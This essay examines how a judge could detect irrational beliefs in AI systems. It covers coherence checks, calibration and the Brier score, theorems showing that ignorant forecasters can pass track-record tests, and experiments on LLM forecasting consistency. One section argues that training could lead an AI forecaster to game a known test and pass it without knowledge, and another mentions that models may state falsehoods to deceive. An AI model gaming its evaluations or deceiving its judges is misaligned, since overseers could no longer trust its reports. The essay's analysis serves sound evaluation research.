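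Greco and Hedden explain in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* that, if uniqueness is true, two rational agents with the same total evidence must hold the same beliefs. So if two systems have seen the same audits and share all their other evidence, and one gives the spy 95% and the other 5%, at least one of them is irrational. A judge can prove this from their answers alone. But the proof doesn't show which one is at fault, because uniqueness implies only that there is a right opinion, not what it is. Systems that learned from different text don't have the same evidence, so their disagreements prove even less.

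If permissivism is true, the disagreement may prove nothing, because both opinions could be rational. But if Jackson and LaFore are right that evidence and standards might together determine the rational opinion in every case, a judge could ask a system for its standards and look for places where it departs from them. For example, a system might rely on the frequency of past cases when it judges fraud but not when it judges spying. It would also be irrational for the system to give the same claim a probability of 95% on Monday and 5% on Tuesday if neither its evidence nor its standards had changed.

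Disagreement proves more when the questions have definite right answers. Suppose two AI graders each sort the same ten pieces of work into good and bad. The first calls four good, and the second calls nine good. At least one of them must be doing badly, missing at least half of the good pieces or at least half of the bad ones. If the first grader finds more than half of the good pieces with its four "good" verdicts, there are at most seven good pieces. If the second finds more than half of the bad pieces with its one "bad" verdict, there is at most one bad piece. Both can't be true, because that would account for at most eight of the ten pieces.

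In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm for language models that grade other models' work. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible set of right answers would let every grader reach it. This requires no knowledge of the subject. But if the graders agree about everything, they could all be completely right or completely wrong, so the alarm can't detect a mistake they all learned from the same human writing. When it does go off, at least one grader has made mistakes, but those could come from misleading evidence instead of bad reasoning.

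### Irrational beliefs or unusual aims

A judge may also watch what a system does. Its behavior depends on its aims as well as its beliefs and reasoning, and different combinations of these can lead to the same actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved how serious this problem is for AI systems that infer what people want by watching them. Such a system has to allow for human irrationality, or it will take every mistake for a preference.

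They divide a person into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of his biases. Consider a man who buys a lottery ticket every week. The natural account is that he wants money and overestimates his chances. But any reward function whatever fits his behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and does what he does. Three extreme accounts are always available:

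- He has no aims at all, and his planner simply produces this behavior.
- He is perfectly rational, and his only aim is to do exactly what he does, ticket included.
- He is perfectly irrational. He always does what is worst by his own aims, and his aim is to avoid doing exactly what he does.

The natural account also has an opposite, in which the man wants to lose money and his planner reverses his wishes before acting on them. More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

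Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest account, doesn't favor the natural account over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account that fits the man must reproduce his behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. The three extreme accounts need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an account can be. The mirror image's program differs from the natural account's by little more than two changes of sign, so the two are about equally simple.

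The natural account is probably longer than the extreme ones, because it has to describe the man's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to specify why, and by how much. Occam's razor therefore seems to favor the extreme accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and their proofs about simplicity assume a programming language in which the extra lines are short. Yet people judge one another irrational all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that nobody could learn these "normative assumptions", the paper's term, from behavior alone.

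Much of this applies to beliefs, since Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the human limitations that make it hard to infer what people want. Suppose a system will pay up to 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains. It may think that rain has a 60% chance and value money equally whether or not it rains. Or it may think that rain has a one-in-three chance and value money three times as much when it rains. Either way, it breaks even at a price of 6. Andrews notes that the standard theory rules out the second kind of valuation, although Echenique and Saito have a version that allows it. Asking the system for a probability doesn't completely solve the problem, because a system that states a falsehood may believe it or may be trying to deceive.

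But beliefs can be true or false, so a judge can check many of them against the facts, whereas no fact could show that a man who loves losing money is mistaken. The judge does have to assume that the system usually tries to report what it believes, but this is a fairly modest assumption. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities fit their decisions, which gives it some support, at least where the models have no reason to deceive. With a belief like the one about the spy, however, the judge has no facts to compare it with and has to rely on assumptions about what a reasonable system would believe.

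### The cost of checking

Even when the linear program would settle whether a system is coherent, running it may be impractical, because it needs a separate line for every combination of outcomes. The time that Andrews's program takes grows as a fixed power of the number of combinations, which doubles with each independent yes-or-no fact. Thirty such facts have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and a capable system has opinions about far more than thirty facts.

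No known shortcut always works for testing whether a set of probabilities is coherent. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that this problem is NP-complete, which Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988. A problem is in NP if people can quickly confirm a "yes" answer with the right evidence, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

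*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) explains why checking coherence is NP-complete. If a set of probabilities is coherent, there is always a short list of weighted combinations of outcomes that proves it by reproducing those probabilities. The list needs at most one more combination than there are stated probabilities. If the system is certain of everything it asserts, checking coherence means checking whether its statements can all be true together, which was the first problem proved NP-complete.

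If a system's probabilities are coherent, a short list of possible cases, weighted to reproduce those probabilities, can prove it. Proving incoherence means showing that no such list is possible. A Dutch book, a set of bets that are fair by the system's own probabilities but lose it money in every case, would do that. But confirming that the system loses in every case may mean checking all the combinations, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short in general.

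A contradiction can also be spread over many statements. Suppose 101 people sit in a ring, and a system says of each pair of neighbors that exactly one of them is a liar. Any hundred of these statements can be true together, with liars and truth-tellers alternating around the ring. All 101 can't be, because an odd number of people can't alternate all the way around. Someone who looks for rings can easily find this contradiction, but the contradictions in a real system's beliefs might follow no such pattern.

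Nobody has proved that the check has to be slow. P versus NP is the open question of whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Checking only small groups of claims takes less computation. Dragonevskiy notes that this can be done in polynomial time for groups up to any fixed size, though a thousand claims contain about 166 million groups of three. He concludes that any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level. A contradiction that appears only among hundreds of claims could therefore escape both the AI system's self-correction and the judge's checks.

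### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

Since perfect coherence may be out of reach, some researchers have looked for a standard that a limited reasoner could meet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed one for beliefs about mathematics, where the usual laws of probability are too demanding. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the definition of π, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't done the calculation should give it a probability of about 10%.

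In their scheme, the reasoner sets a price each day for a ticket on every mathematical statement. A ticket is worth a dollar if its statement is true. A slow process proves one theorem after another, while traders buy and sell tickets using strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that achieves this.

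A reasoner that traders cannot exploit for unlimited profit has many good properties. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes a long time to run. If the reasoner's probabilities for the three outputs kept adding up to 1.1 on new inputs, a trader could repeatedly sell one ticket on each output for a total of $1.10, pay out one dollar on the correct one and keep ten cents. These profits would grow without limit, so the sum must approach 1, even before anyone knows the outputs.

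A logical inductor also can't approach certainty that a statement is false unless the statement can be disproved. A trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, getting at least one ticket each time. If the price kept falling toward zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of tickets on a statement that might still be true. For statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, the guarantee only keeps the final probability away from 0 and 1, which leaves a wide range.

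The protection applies only to the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its probability for every statement is set to zero on day 23. Traders can make only a limited profit from any finite number of bad days, and only unlimited profits violate the standard. The algorithm's known rates of improvement are also poor. Even a proof that an AI system was a logical inductor would therefore guarantee nothing about its answer on any particular day.

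## What a track record can show

A judge who finds no fault in a system's answers can wait and compare its predictions with what happens. This track record would expose the coherent forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by 150%. But economists have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a wide range of tests of its track record. How far these proofs apply to AI depends on their assumptions.

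### Calibration and accuracy

Suppose rain falls every second day for 100 days. One forecaster knows the pattern and gives a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry ones. Another says 50% every day. It rains on half of those days, so he is perfectly calibrated, although he knows nothing about the pattern.

Foster and Hart (2022) use this example in *Calibeating* to argue that people should test experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. Like the score in Joyce's argument, the Brier score averages the squared distances between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. The forecaster who knows the pattern scores 0, while the one who always says 50% is off by 0.5 every day and scores 0.25.

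The Brier score is the sum of two parts. To find them, group the days by the forecast that someone gave. The calibration part is the average squared distance between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. The refinement part measures how mixed the weather was within each group, and it is 0 if every group was all wet or all dry. A third forecaster, who gives 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones, shows how the two parts can differ:

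| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If it rains on half the days, a forecaster who always says 50% is better calibrated than one who says 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day, even though the second has sorted the days perfectly and only the numbers are wrong. Anyone can correct those numbers by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Foster and Hart proved that this procedure eventually removes the calibration part of any forecaster's score, whatever the weather does. It can't remove the refinement part, because lowering that takes knowledge of which days are alike.

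If each day's weather were as random as a coin toss, no forecaster could get a Brier score better than 0.25 in the long run. A score of 0.25 might therefore come from ignorance or from a full understanding of unpredictable weather. Foster and Vohra make the same point about a logarithmic score in *Calibration* (2011). Such scores are good for comparing two forecasters, but a judge can't use them to decide whether one forecaster knows the true probabilities without knowing in advance how predictable the weather is.

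### Staying calibrated without any knowledge

A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated only if it rains half the time. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather.

To guarantee good calibration whatever the weather, a forecaster must choose his forecasts partly at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance, send rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. It would then rain every time he forecast a 30% chance and never when he forecast 70%. If the forecaster picks at random, the opponent can know the odds of each forecast but not which one he will give.

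Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The forecaster counts as calibrated if it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. If either forecast meets its condition, the forecaster uses it. If neither does, the forecaster picks between them at random, favoring the one with the smaller error.

For example, suppose a forecaster says either 25%, for chances up to half, or 75%, for chances above half, while an opponent chooses the weather without seeing which he picks. He has used each forecast 50 times. It rained on 30 of the 25% days, five more than half, and on 15 of the 75% days, ten fewer than half. He now picks 25% with probability 2/3 and 75% with probability 1/3. If it rains, he has a 2/3 chance of increasing the error of five and a 1/3 chance of reducing the error of ten. Weighted by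 the size of the errors, these effects cancel, because 2/3 of 5 equals 1/3 of 10. If it stays dry, both effects reverse and cancel again. The opponent therefore can't push the errors up steadily, and they shrink toward zero as a share of all the days. With a finer set of forecasts, the forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as he likes.

A judge could apply stricter checks by testing calibration on selected days. Suppose two dry days and two wet days alternate forever. Someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on the odd days and on the even days. But the day after two dry days is always wet, so a judge who looked only at those days would find him miscalibrated. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a proof by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that even if the judge applies every rule for choosing days that a computer could run, some forecasting method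 will eventually pass all the checks on any sequence of weather.

### Why other tests fail too

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result far beyond calibration, to every test that gives a verdict after a finite time and is very likely to pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever these are. For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing can randomize his forecasts so that he is almost as likely to pass, whatever the weather turns out to be.

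The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent called Nature. The forecaster picks a theory, which gives a probability of rain for each day based on the weather so far. Nature picks the weather, and the forecaster wins if he passes the test. Suppose Nature had to go first and announce a random method for picking the weather. That method would also give a probability of rain for each day, so the forecaster could report it as his theory. He would then be a true expert, and the test passes true experts, so he would win whatever method Nature announced.

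The next step uses the minimax theorem of game theory. Under some technical conditions, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, neither side gains by learning the other's random strategy before choosing its own. The forecaster must then have a random strategy that wins almost as often when he goes first as when he goes second. This strategy works against any weather, so he can use it without knowing anything about the weather.

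The proof shows only that the strategy exists, but in some cases it can be written down. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example in which the judge compares the forecaster with a benchmark and passes him if he gave the actual weather a higher probability than the benchmark did. If the test lasts ten days and the benchmark treats each day as a fair coin toss, each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. He fails only if the sequence he picked occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance whatever the weather does. An honest expert who agreed with the benchmark would fail every time.

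Later work removed most of the limits on the judge. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, let the judge collect data forever and reject the forecaster at any point. They also considered contracts that pay the forecaster in advance and punish him if he fails. An ignorant forecaster who judges such a contract by his worst case would accept any that an informed one would, however severe the punishment. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, let the judge wait for the whole infinite record before deciding. His proof covers all Borel tests, which include every test anyone is likely to use.

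These results depend on four conditions:

- The test almost always passes a true expert, whatever the true probabilities are.
- The judge sees only the forecasts that the expert gives as events unfold, and not what he would have predicted if things had gone differently.
- The forecaster is strategic. He knows the test, or at least the odds with which the judge will choose among several tests, and he picks his forecasts in order to pass.
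- The forecaster has unlimited computing power.

A secret test violates the third condition. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that no single strategy has a positive chance of passing every test that gives true experts at least an even chance, so a forecaster who can't guess how likely he is to face each test has no guarantee of passing. A good record still has some value. The theorems prove that someone without knowledge could pass, but he would have to aim his forecasts at the test, and most ignorant forecasters would fail.

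### Tests that can catch a false expert

One solution is to require a complete theory at the start, including predictions for cases that may never occur. Dekel and Feinberg's *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (2005) presents the first such test that no strategy can be sure of passing. Its proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) presents a test that works without this hypothesis.

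Pomatto's slides explain the mechanism with swans. Suppose a forecaster's theory gives a 50% chance that all swans are white and a 50% chance that each swan is white with probability 0.9. The chance that the first 22 swans are white and a later one is black is then 0.5 × 0.9²², or just under 5%. The judge announces that she will reject the theory if this happens, so a true expert has less than a 5% chance of failing. Every theory has a run length like this, because the chance of a white run that later ends shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. A false expert can pick his theory at random, but if he picks from a finite list, a white run as long as the longest of their run lengths, followed by a black swan, would lead the judge to reject every theory on it.

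To calculate the number 22, the judge had to know, before seeing any swans, what the theory predicted after long runs of white ones. She can't learn that from forecasts made one day at a time. The method is also slow. If no black swan ever appears, every forecaster passes, and according to Foster and Vohra's survey, rejecting an ignorant one can take an extremely long time.

A judge can also compare experts with one another. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, look at the periods in which one expert gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the two keep disagreeing, at least one will fail the test. A true expert is sure to pass, and a false expert tested alongside one will fail in all but a small set of possible worlds.

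The comparison is much weaker if none of the forecasters is a true expert. A stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test will almost never pass two false experts together, but it also fails some true ones. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a group of false experts can pass any comparison that always selects a true expert when there is one.

Limits on a forecaster's computing power also help the judge. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) showed that a judge with somewhat more computing power than a forecaster can construct a test that he fails. She simulates his method and works out a sequence of outcomes that he will find unlikely at every step. If that sequence occurs, she rejects anyone who gave it a tiny probability. She will rarely reject a true expert, because an event with a tiny true probability rarely occurs.

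Fortnow and Vohra also described a test that is easy to run but hard to cheat. The outcomes, written as zeros and ones, may contain a large number followed by its prime factors. If they do, the judge rejects any forecaster who gave those factors a tiny probability after seeing the number. To pass on every sequence, a false expert would have to be able to factor any number, which Fortnow and Vohra thought no fast method could do. Weather records, however, don't list numbers with their prime factors. The result shows that some tests are hard to cheat, although the simple procedure with forecasts of 25% and 75% easily cheats others.

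Finally, the judge can rule out some theories in advance. Pomatto worked out exactly when this helps. Suppose everyone agrees that a coin has some fixed chance of heads, and the expert claims to know it. An observer who starts out thinking all chances equally likely gives heads 50% on the first toss, but about 70% after 70 heads in 100 tosses. No coin with a fixed chance behaves like this, so her average over the possible coins is not a possible coin. Pomatto proved that a test that is fair to true experts can catch a false one if, for some observer of this kind, the average is far enough from every theory the judge allows. If the judge allows every theory, the average is always one of them, and Sandroni's proof applies.

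The judge can use the same observer as a benchmark and pass an expert who assigned the actual tosses a higher probability than the observer did. If 70 of 100 tosses come up heads, an expert who announced a 70% chance of heads on each toss assigned that exact sequence about nine times the observer's probability. An expert who announced 50% assigned it about 1/430 of the observer's probability.

However, Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a judge who knew the world was this simple could estimate the chance from the data and wouldn't need an expert. The method also rejects true experts whose theories are not on the list. In Yudkowsky's case, an AI that had discovered something its owner thought impossible would fail before any evidence came in.

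### Applying the theorems to AI

The papers on expert testing are about people who pretend to know things, and what follows extends their reasoning to AI. A language model that forecasts elections is usually not trying to fool anyone, but the theorems require only that the forecasts come from the right kind of strategy, however the forecaster arrived at it. Training that rewards a system for passing a known test favors any strategy that passes. The procedure with the two forecasts needs little more than a running count of past errors, so a trained system might arrive at something similar without intending to deceive.

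If developers train a system only to be calibrated, it can succeed by giving the average frequency every time. The Brier score is a safer reward because, as Foster and Hart note, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Training on it therefore favors knowledge, but only about questions whose outcomes the developers can feed back to the system.

Judges can no longer rely on limits to a forecaster's computing power to protect them from being misled. In their survey, Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, and any modern AI forecaster is far more complicated than the formula that scores it.

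An AI is easier to examine than a human expert in one respect, because a judge can copy it and ask each copy about a different course of events. The answers would come close to giving the judge the whole theory that Dekel and Feinberg's test requires. Developers already do something similar, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. They wipe a forecasting program's memory, show it a snapshot of past data and run it again on the same question, which nobody can do with a human.

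There are at least three obstacles. Even a few dozen events can unfold in too many ways to check, so the judge can only sample them. A system may also treat an invented history differently from a real one. And a system that is good at ordinary forecasts may be bad at conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Testing a system on real past events avoids invented histories, but the system may already have information about how those events turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to distrust several papers that claimed AI had caught up with the best human forecasters.

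If the judge compares several AI systems instead, Feinberg and Stewart's test can't detect a mistake that all the systems share. Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm for AI graders has the same weakness.

### What AI forecasting records cover

AI systems now have long forecasting records on politics, economics and world events, and their results have improved quickly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters beat the bots by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

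The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. On its Brier scale, where lower scores are better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 0.117, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. At that point, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 ahead of the best models and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. On September 5, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants.

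The evidence for parity is reasonably good, but it has weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the system from the company Cassi AI. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Such a result can't rule out a small difference. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are compared with human scores from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

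*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a problem that matters more for hidden irrational beliefs. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. By August 11, 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A system could therefore score very well on these questions by copying the price. Copying is sensible, but a judge could not learn from the score how the system reasons when it has no price to copy.

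A good record supports trust in a method on questions like the ones in the record, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of question. Some questions will never be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, partly because the country doesn't routinely measure how many people have colds. People may therefore be unable to tell in 2040 whether infections halved. Even a clear answer would prove little about the forecast, since things with a 7% chance sometimes happen.

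The belief about the undetectable spy is a purer case, because it can never affect a system's Brier score, whether the system gives his existence 95% or 5%. Other irrational beliefs may eventually be tested and still barely change an average score. If a system gives 95% to a falsehood, that adds about 0.9 to its total squared error. Over 1,000 forecasts, this worsens its Brier score by about 0.0009, roughly a twentieth of the gap between the best models and superforecasters in late 2025.

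Yudkowsky's imagined AI had a well-calibrated record on a couple of hundred claims, but its owner presumably checked those claims because they were checkable, and few of them can have seemed insane. A better guide would be a record of the times when the AI said something its owner found absurd and the facts later settled the matter. The owner would learn more about the new claim from even a few dozen such cases than from the other two hundred, as long as people could have been wrong in those cases for reasons similar to the ones that could make them wrong about the new claim.

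## Experiments that test language models without knowing the right answers

A judge can start testing a system before any of its predictions come due by checking whether its answers contradict one another. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this for AI systems whose answers nobody is skilled enough to grade, such as chess engines, which play better than any human. Even if nobody knows exactly how good a position is for White, an engine should rate it equally good for Black after the board is turned around and the colors are swapped. The researchers also tested forecasts by GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, which failed even simple checks, such as whether their probabilities for an event happening and not happening added up to 100%.

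### Forecasts that should fit together

In a later, larger study of forecasts, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten rules of logic and probability into tests. One rule is that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Another is that the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event if the first happens, must equal the probability of both. They collected questions from two forecasting sites, generated others from news articles, and used a language model to write related versions of each. The forecasters ran on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

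Researchers measured the inconsistency of language models' forecasts by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market that used the forecasts as prices. In their market, errors near 0% and 100% allow the most profit. Giving 89% to an event and 1% to its negation allows more than five times as much profit as giving them 50% and 60%, although both pairs miss 100% by ten points. A forecaster failed a check if its answers allowed at least as much profit as the second pair. o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites and 52% on questions from the news.

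Researchers disagree about how strictly to judge inconsistency. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a Dutch book is possible, because the size of the profit depends on the stakes. Paleka and colleagues tolerate small differences, since a forecaster that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful.

Andrews and Sarkar searched for Dutch books in the probabilities given by 15 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. They showed each model 60 days of returns on a share and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 events describing the next day's return. The average guaranteed profit per unit of stakes ranged from about 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make a typical set of Mistral Small 3.2's probabilities coherent, at least one of them would have to change by about 20 percentage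 points.

The researchers also varied the requests to GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made its forecasts less coherent and could increase incoherence tenfold. Incoherence rose most when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A genuine headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent. When the researchers asked for all 14 probabilities at once, the incoherence almost vanished, which fits with what Goldstein concedes, that a model may be coherent within one conversation. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical on all five attempts. The contradictions were therefore mostly stable, and a judge who only repeated a question would have missed them.

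The search works just as well on distant events. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about the share's return on a single day two, five or ten years later, its answers were three to four times as incoherent as its answers about the next day.

### Choices that contradict one another

A money pump is a series of trades that exploits circular preferences. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper reported in 2025 that people can build both Dutch books and money pumps against language models. They also proposed correcting the models' answers afterward to remove this weakness.

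A broader test uses the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent that obeys them chooses as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
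- Independence: an agent that prefers Rome to Oslo also prefers a coin toss between Rome and staying home to a coin toss between Oslo and staying home.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote questions that test these axioms and found that models that reason before answering obey them more often, across model families and sizes. They then tried to induce fear in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, by describing a fearful state in its instructions. The model stopped gambling almost entirely, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure payment. Its choices implied that it gave little weight even to high probabilities of winning. Yet its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so a test of the axioms alone would barely have detected the change.

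Without any such instructions, the same model strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds. Someone who avoids the unknown odds whichever side he is offered breaks the axioms, because he can't consistently believe that both sides have less than an even chance. But Andrews points out that some people consider this caution desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty, so whether it counts as irrational depends on the standard.

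The evidence on transitivity is mixed. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found their choices generally transitive. Violations occurred only in versions further trained as chatbots. Moral choices seem to be less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied in severity and order of presentation. Only 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12.

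### Opinions that move in a predictable direction

A rational reasoner can't expect its own opinion to rise or fall on average. Suppose a doctor gives a 30% probability to an illness before a blood test. A positive result would raise this to 60%, and a negative one would lower it to 20%. She must expect a positive result 25% of the time, since 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. If she expected one more often, her average future probability would be above 30%, and she should already have raised her present one. Statisticians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value a martingale.

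He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this rule to look for belief entrenchment, the tendency to move further toward one's starting opinion while reasoning, whatever the evidence says. They recorded each opinion *b* and the change Δ*b* that followed as the model reasoned. Then they fitted a straight line to the results:

Δ*b* = *M* × *b* + *c*

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If the rule holds, the average change is zero at every starting point, so *M* is zero. A positive *M* means that high opinions tend to rise relative to low ones.

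The experiments used three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket, and others were value-laden questions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. In the third kind, the model had to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given the abstract, the reviews and the replies to them. The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of itself, with no special instructions, an instruction to consider that it might be wrong, or an instruction to argue only for its existing opinion.

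With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for value-laden questions. A score of 0.1 means that one step of reasoning widens the gap between an opinion that started at 80% and one that started at 30% by five points on average. The effect can build up over many steps. DeepSeek R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason, was less prone to entrenchment than the other models.

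The instructions made little difference to the average score, which was 0.075 without instructions, 0.072 when the model was told to question itself and 0.082 when it was told to argue for one side, with overlapping margins of error. The instruction to argue for one side mattered more on forecasts, where it raised GPT-4o's score from 0.002 to 0.090. But all three negative scores came from paper reviews in which the models had that same instruction, which is hard to explain if the score measures only stubbornness.

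Debate reduced the scores, especially on forecasts, where 12 of 18 were negative and none differed reliably from zero. This may be partly because opinions changed less during debates. A reasoner that never changes its mind has a Martingale Score of exactly zero, as does one that raises every opinion by ten points. The system that believes in the undetectable spy would also pass, because its opinion stays at 95% after every audit.

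The scores may also partly measure how the reasoning swayed GPT-4o, rather than the opinions of the model that wrote it. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and gave a probability after every step, but its instructions asked for its own assessment as an independent observer. Two people and three other models given the same task mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, but this doesn't show whose opinion they were measuring. Random errors in the readings are less of a worry. If a starting opinion reads too high by accident, the next reading will probably be lower, which pushes the score down. The positive scores appeared despite this.

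### Entrenchment or an underconfident first answer

He and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign of confirmation bias, but overly cautious first answers would produce one too. Suppose a doctor gives each patient in one group a 70% chance of being ill and each patient in another a 30% chance, when 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill. A perfect test then moves her estimate to 100% for each ill patient and 0% for each healthy one. Her average estimate rises from 70% to 80% in the first group and falls from 30% to 20% in the second, so her Martingale Score is 0.5, even though she followed Bayes' rule every time. She didn't expect these shifts in her averages, but anyone who knew that her first answers were too cautious could have predicted them.

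Much less caution than this would produce the scores that He and colleagues found. If the doctor said 77% when she should have said 80%, and 23% when she should have said 20%, her score would be 0.1. He and colleagues report scores per step, so a model's caution would have to wear off gradually to produce them, which is plausible if the model works through a question in stages.

Underconfidence and entrenchment both break the martingale rule, since a reasoner that could justify 80% from the start should have given that figure. An underconfident reasoner ends up with a better opinion than it started with, while an entrenched one becomes surer without good reason. Telling them apart requires knowing the outcomes. Suppose a model's reasoning raises its estimates for a set of events from 77% to 80%. If 80% of the events happened, its first estimates were too cautious, but if only 70% happened,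 its reasoning took it further from the truth.

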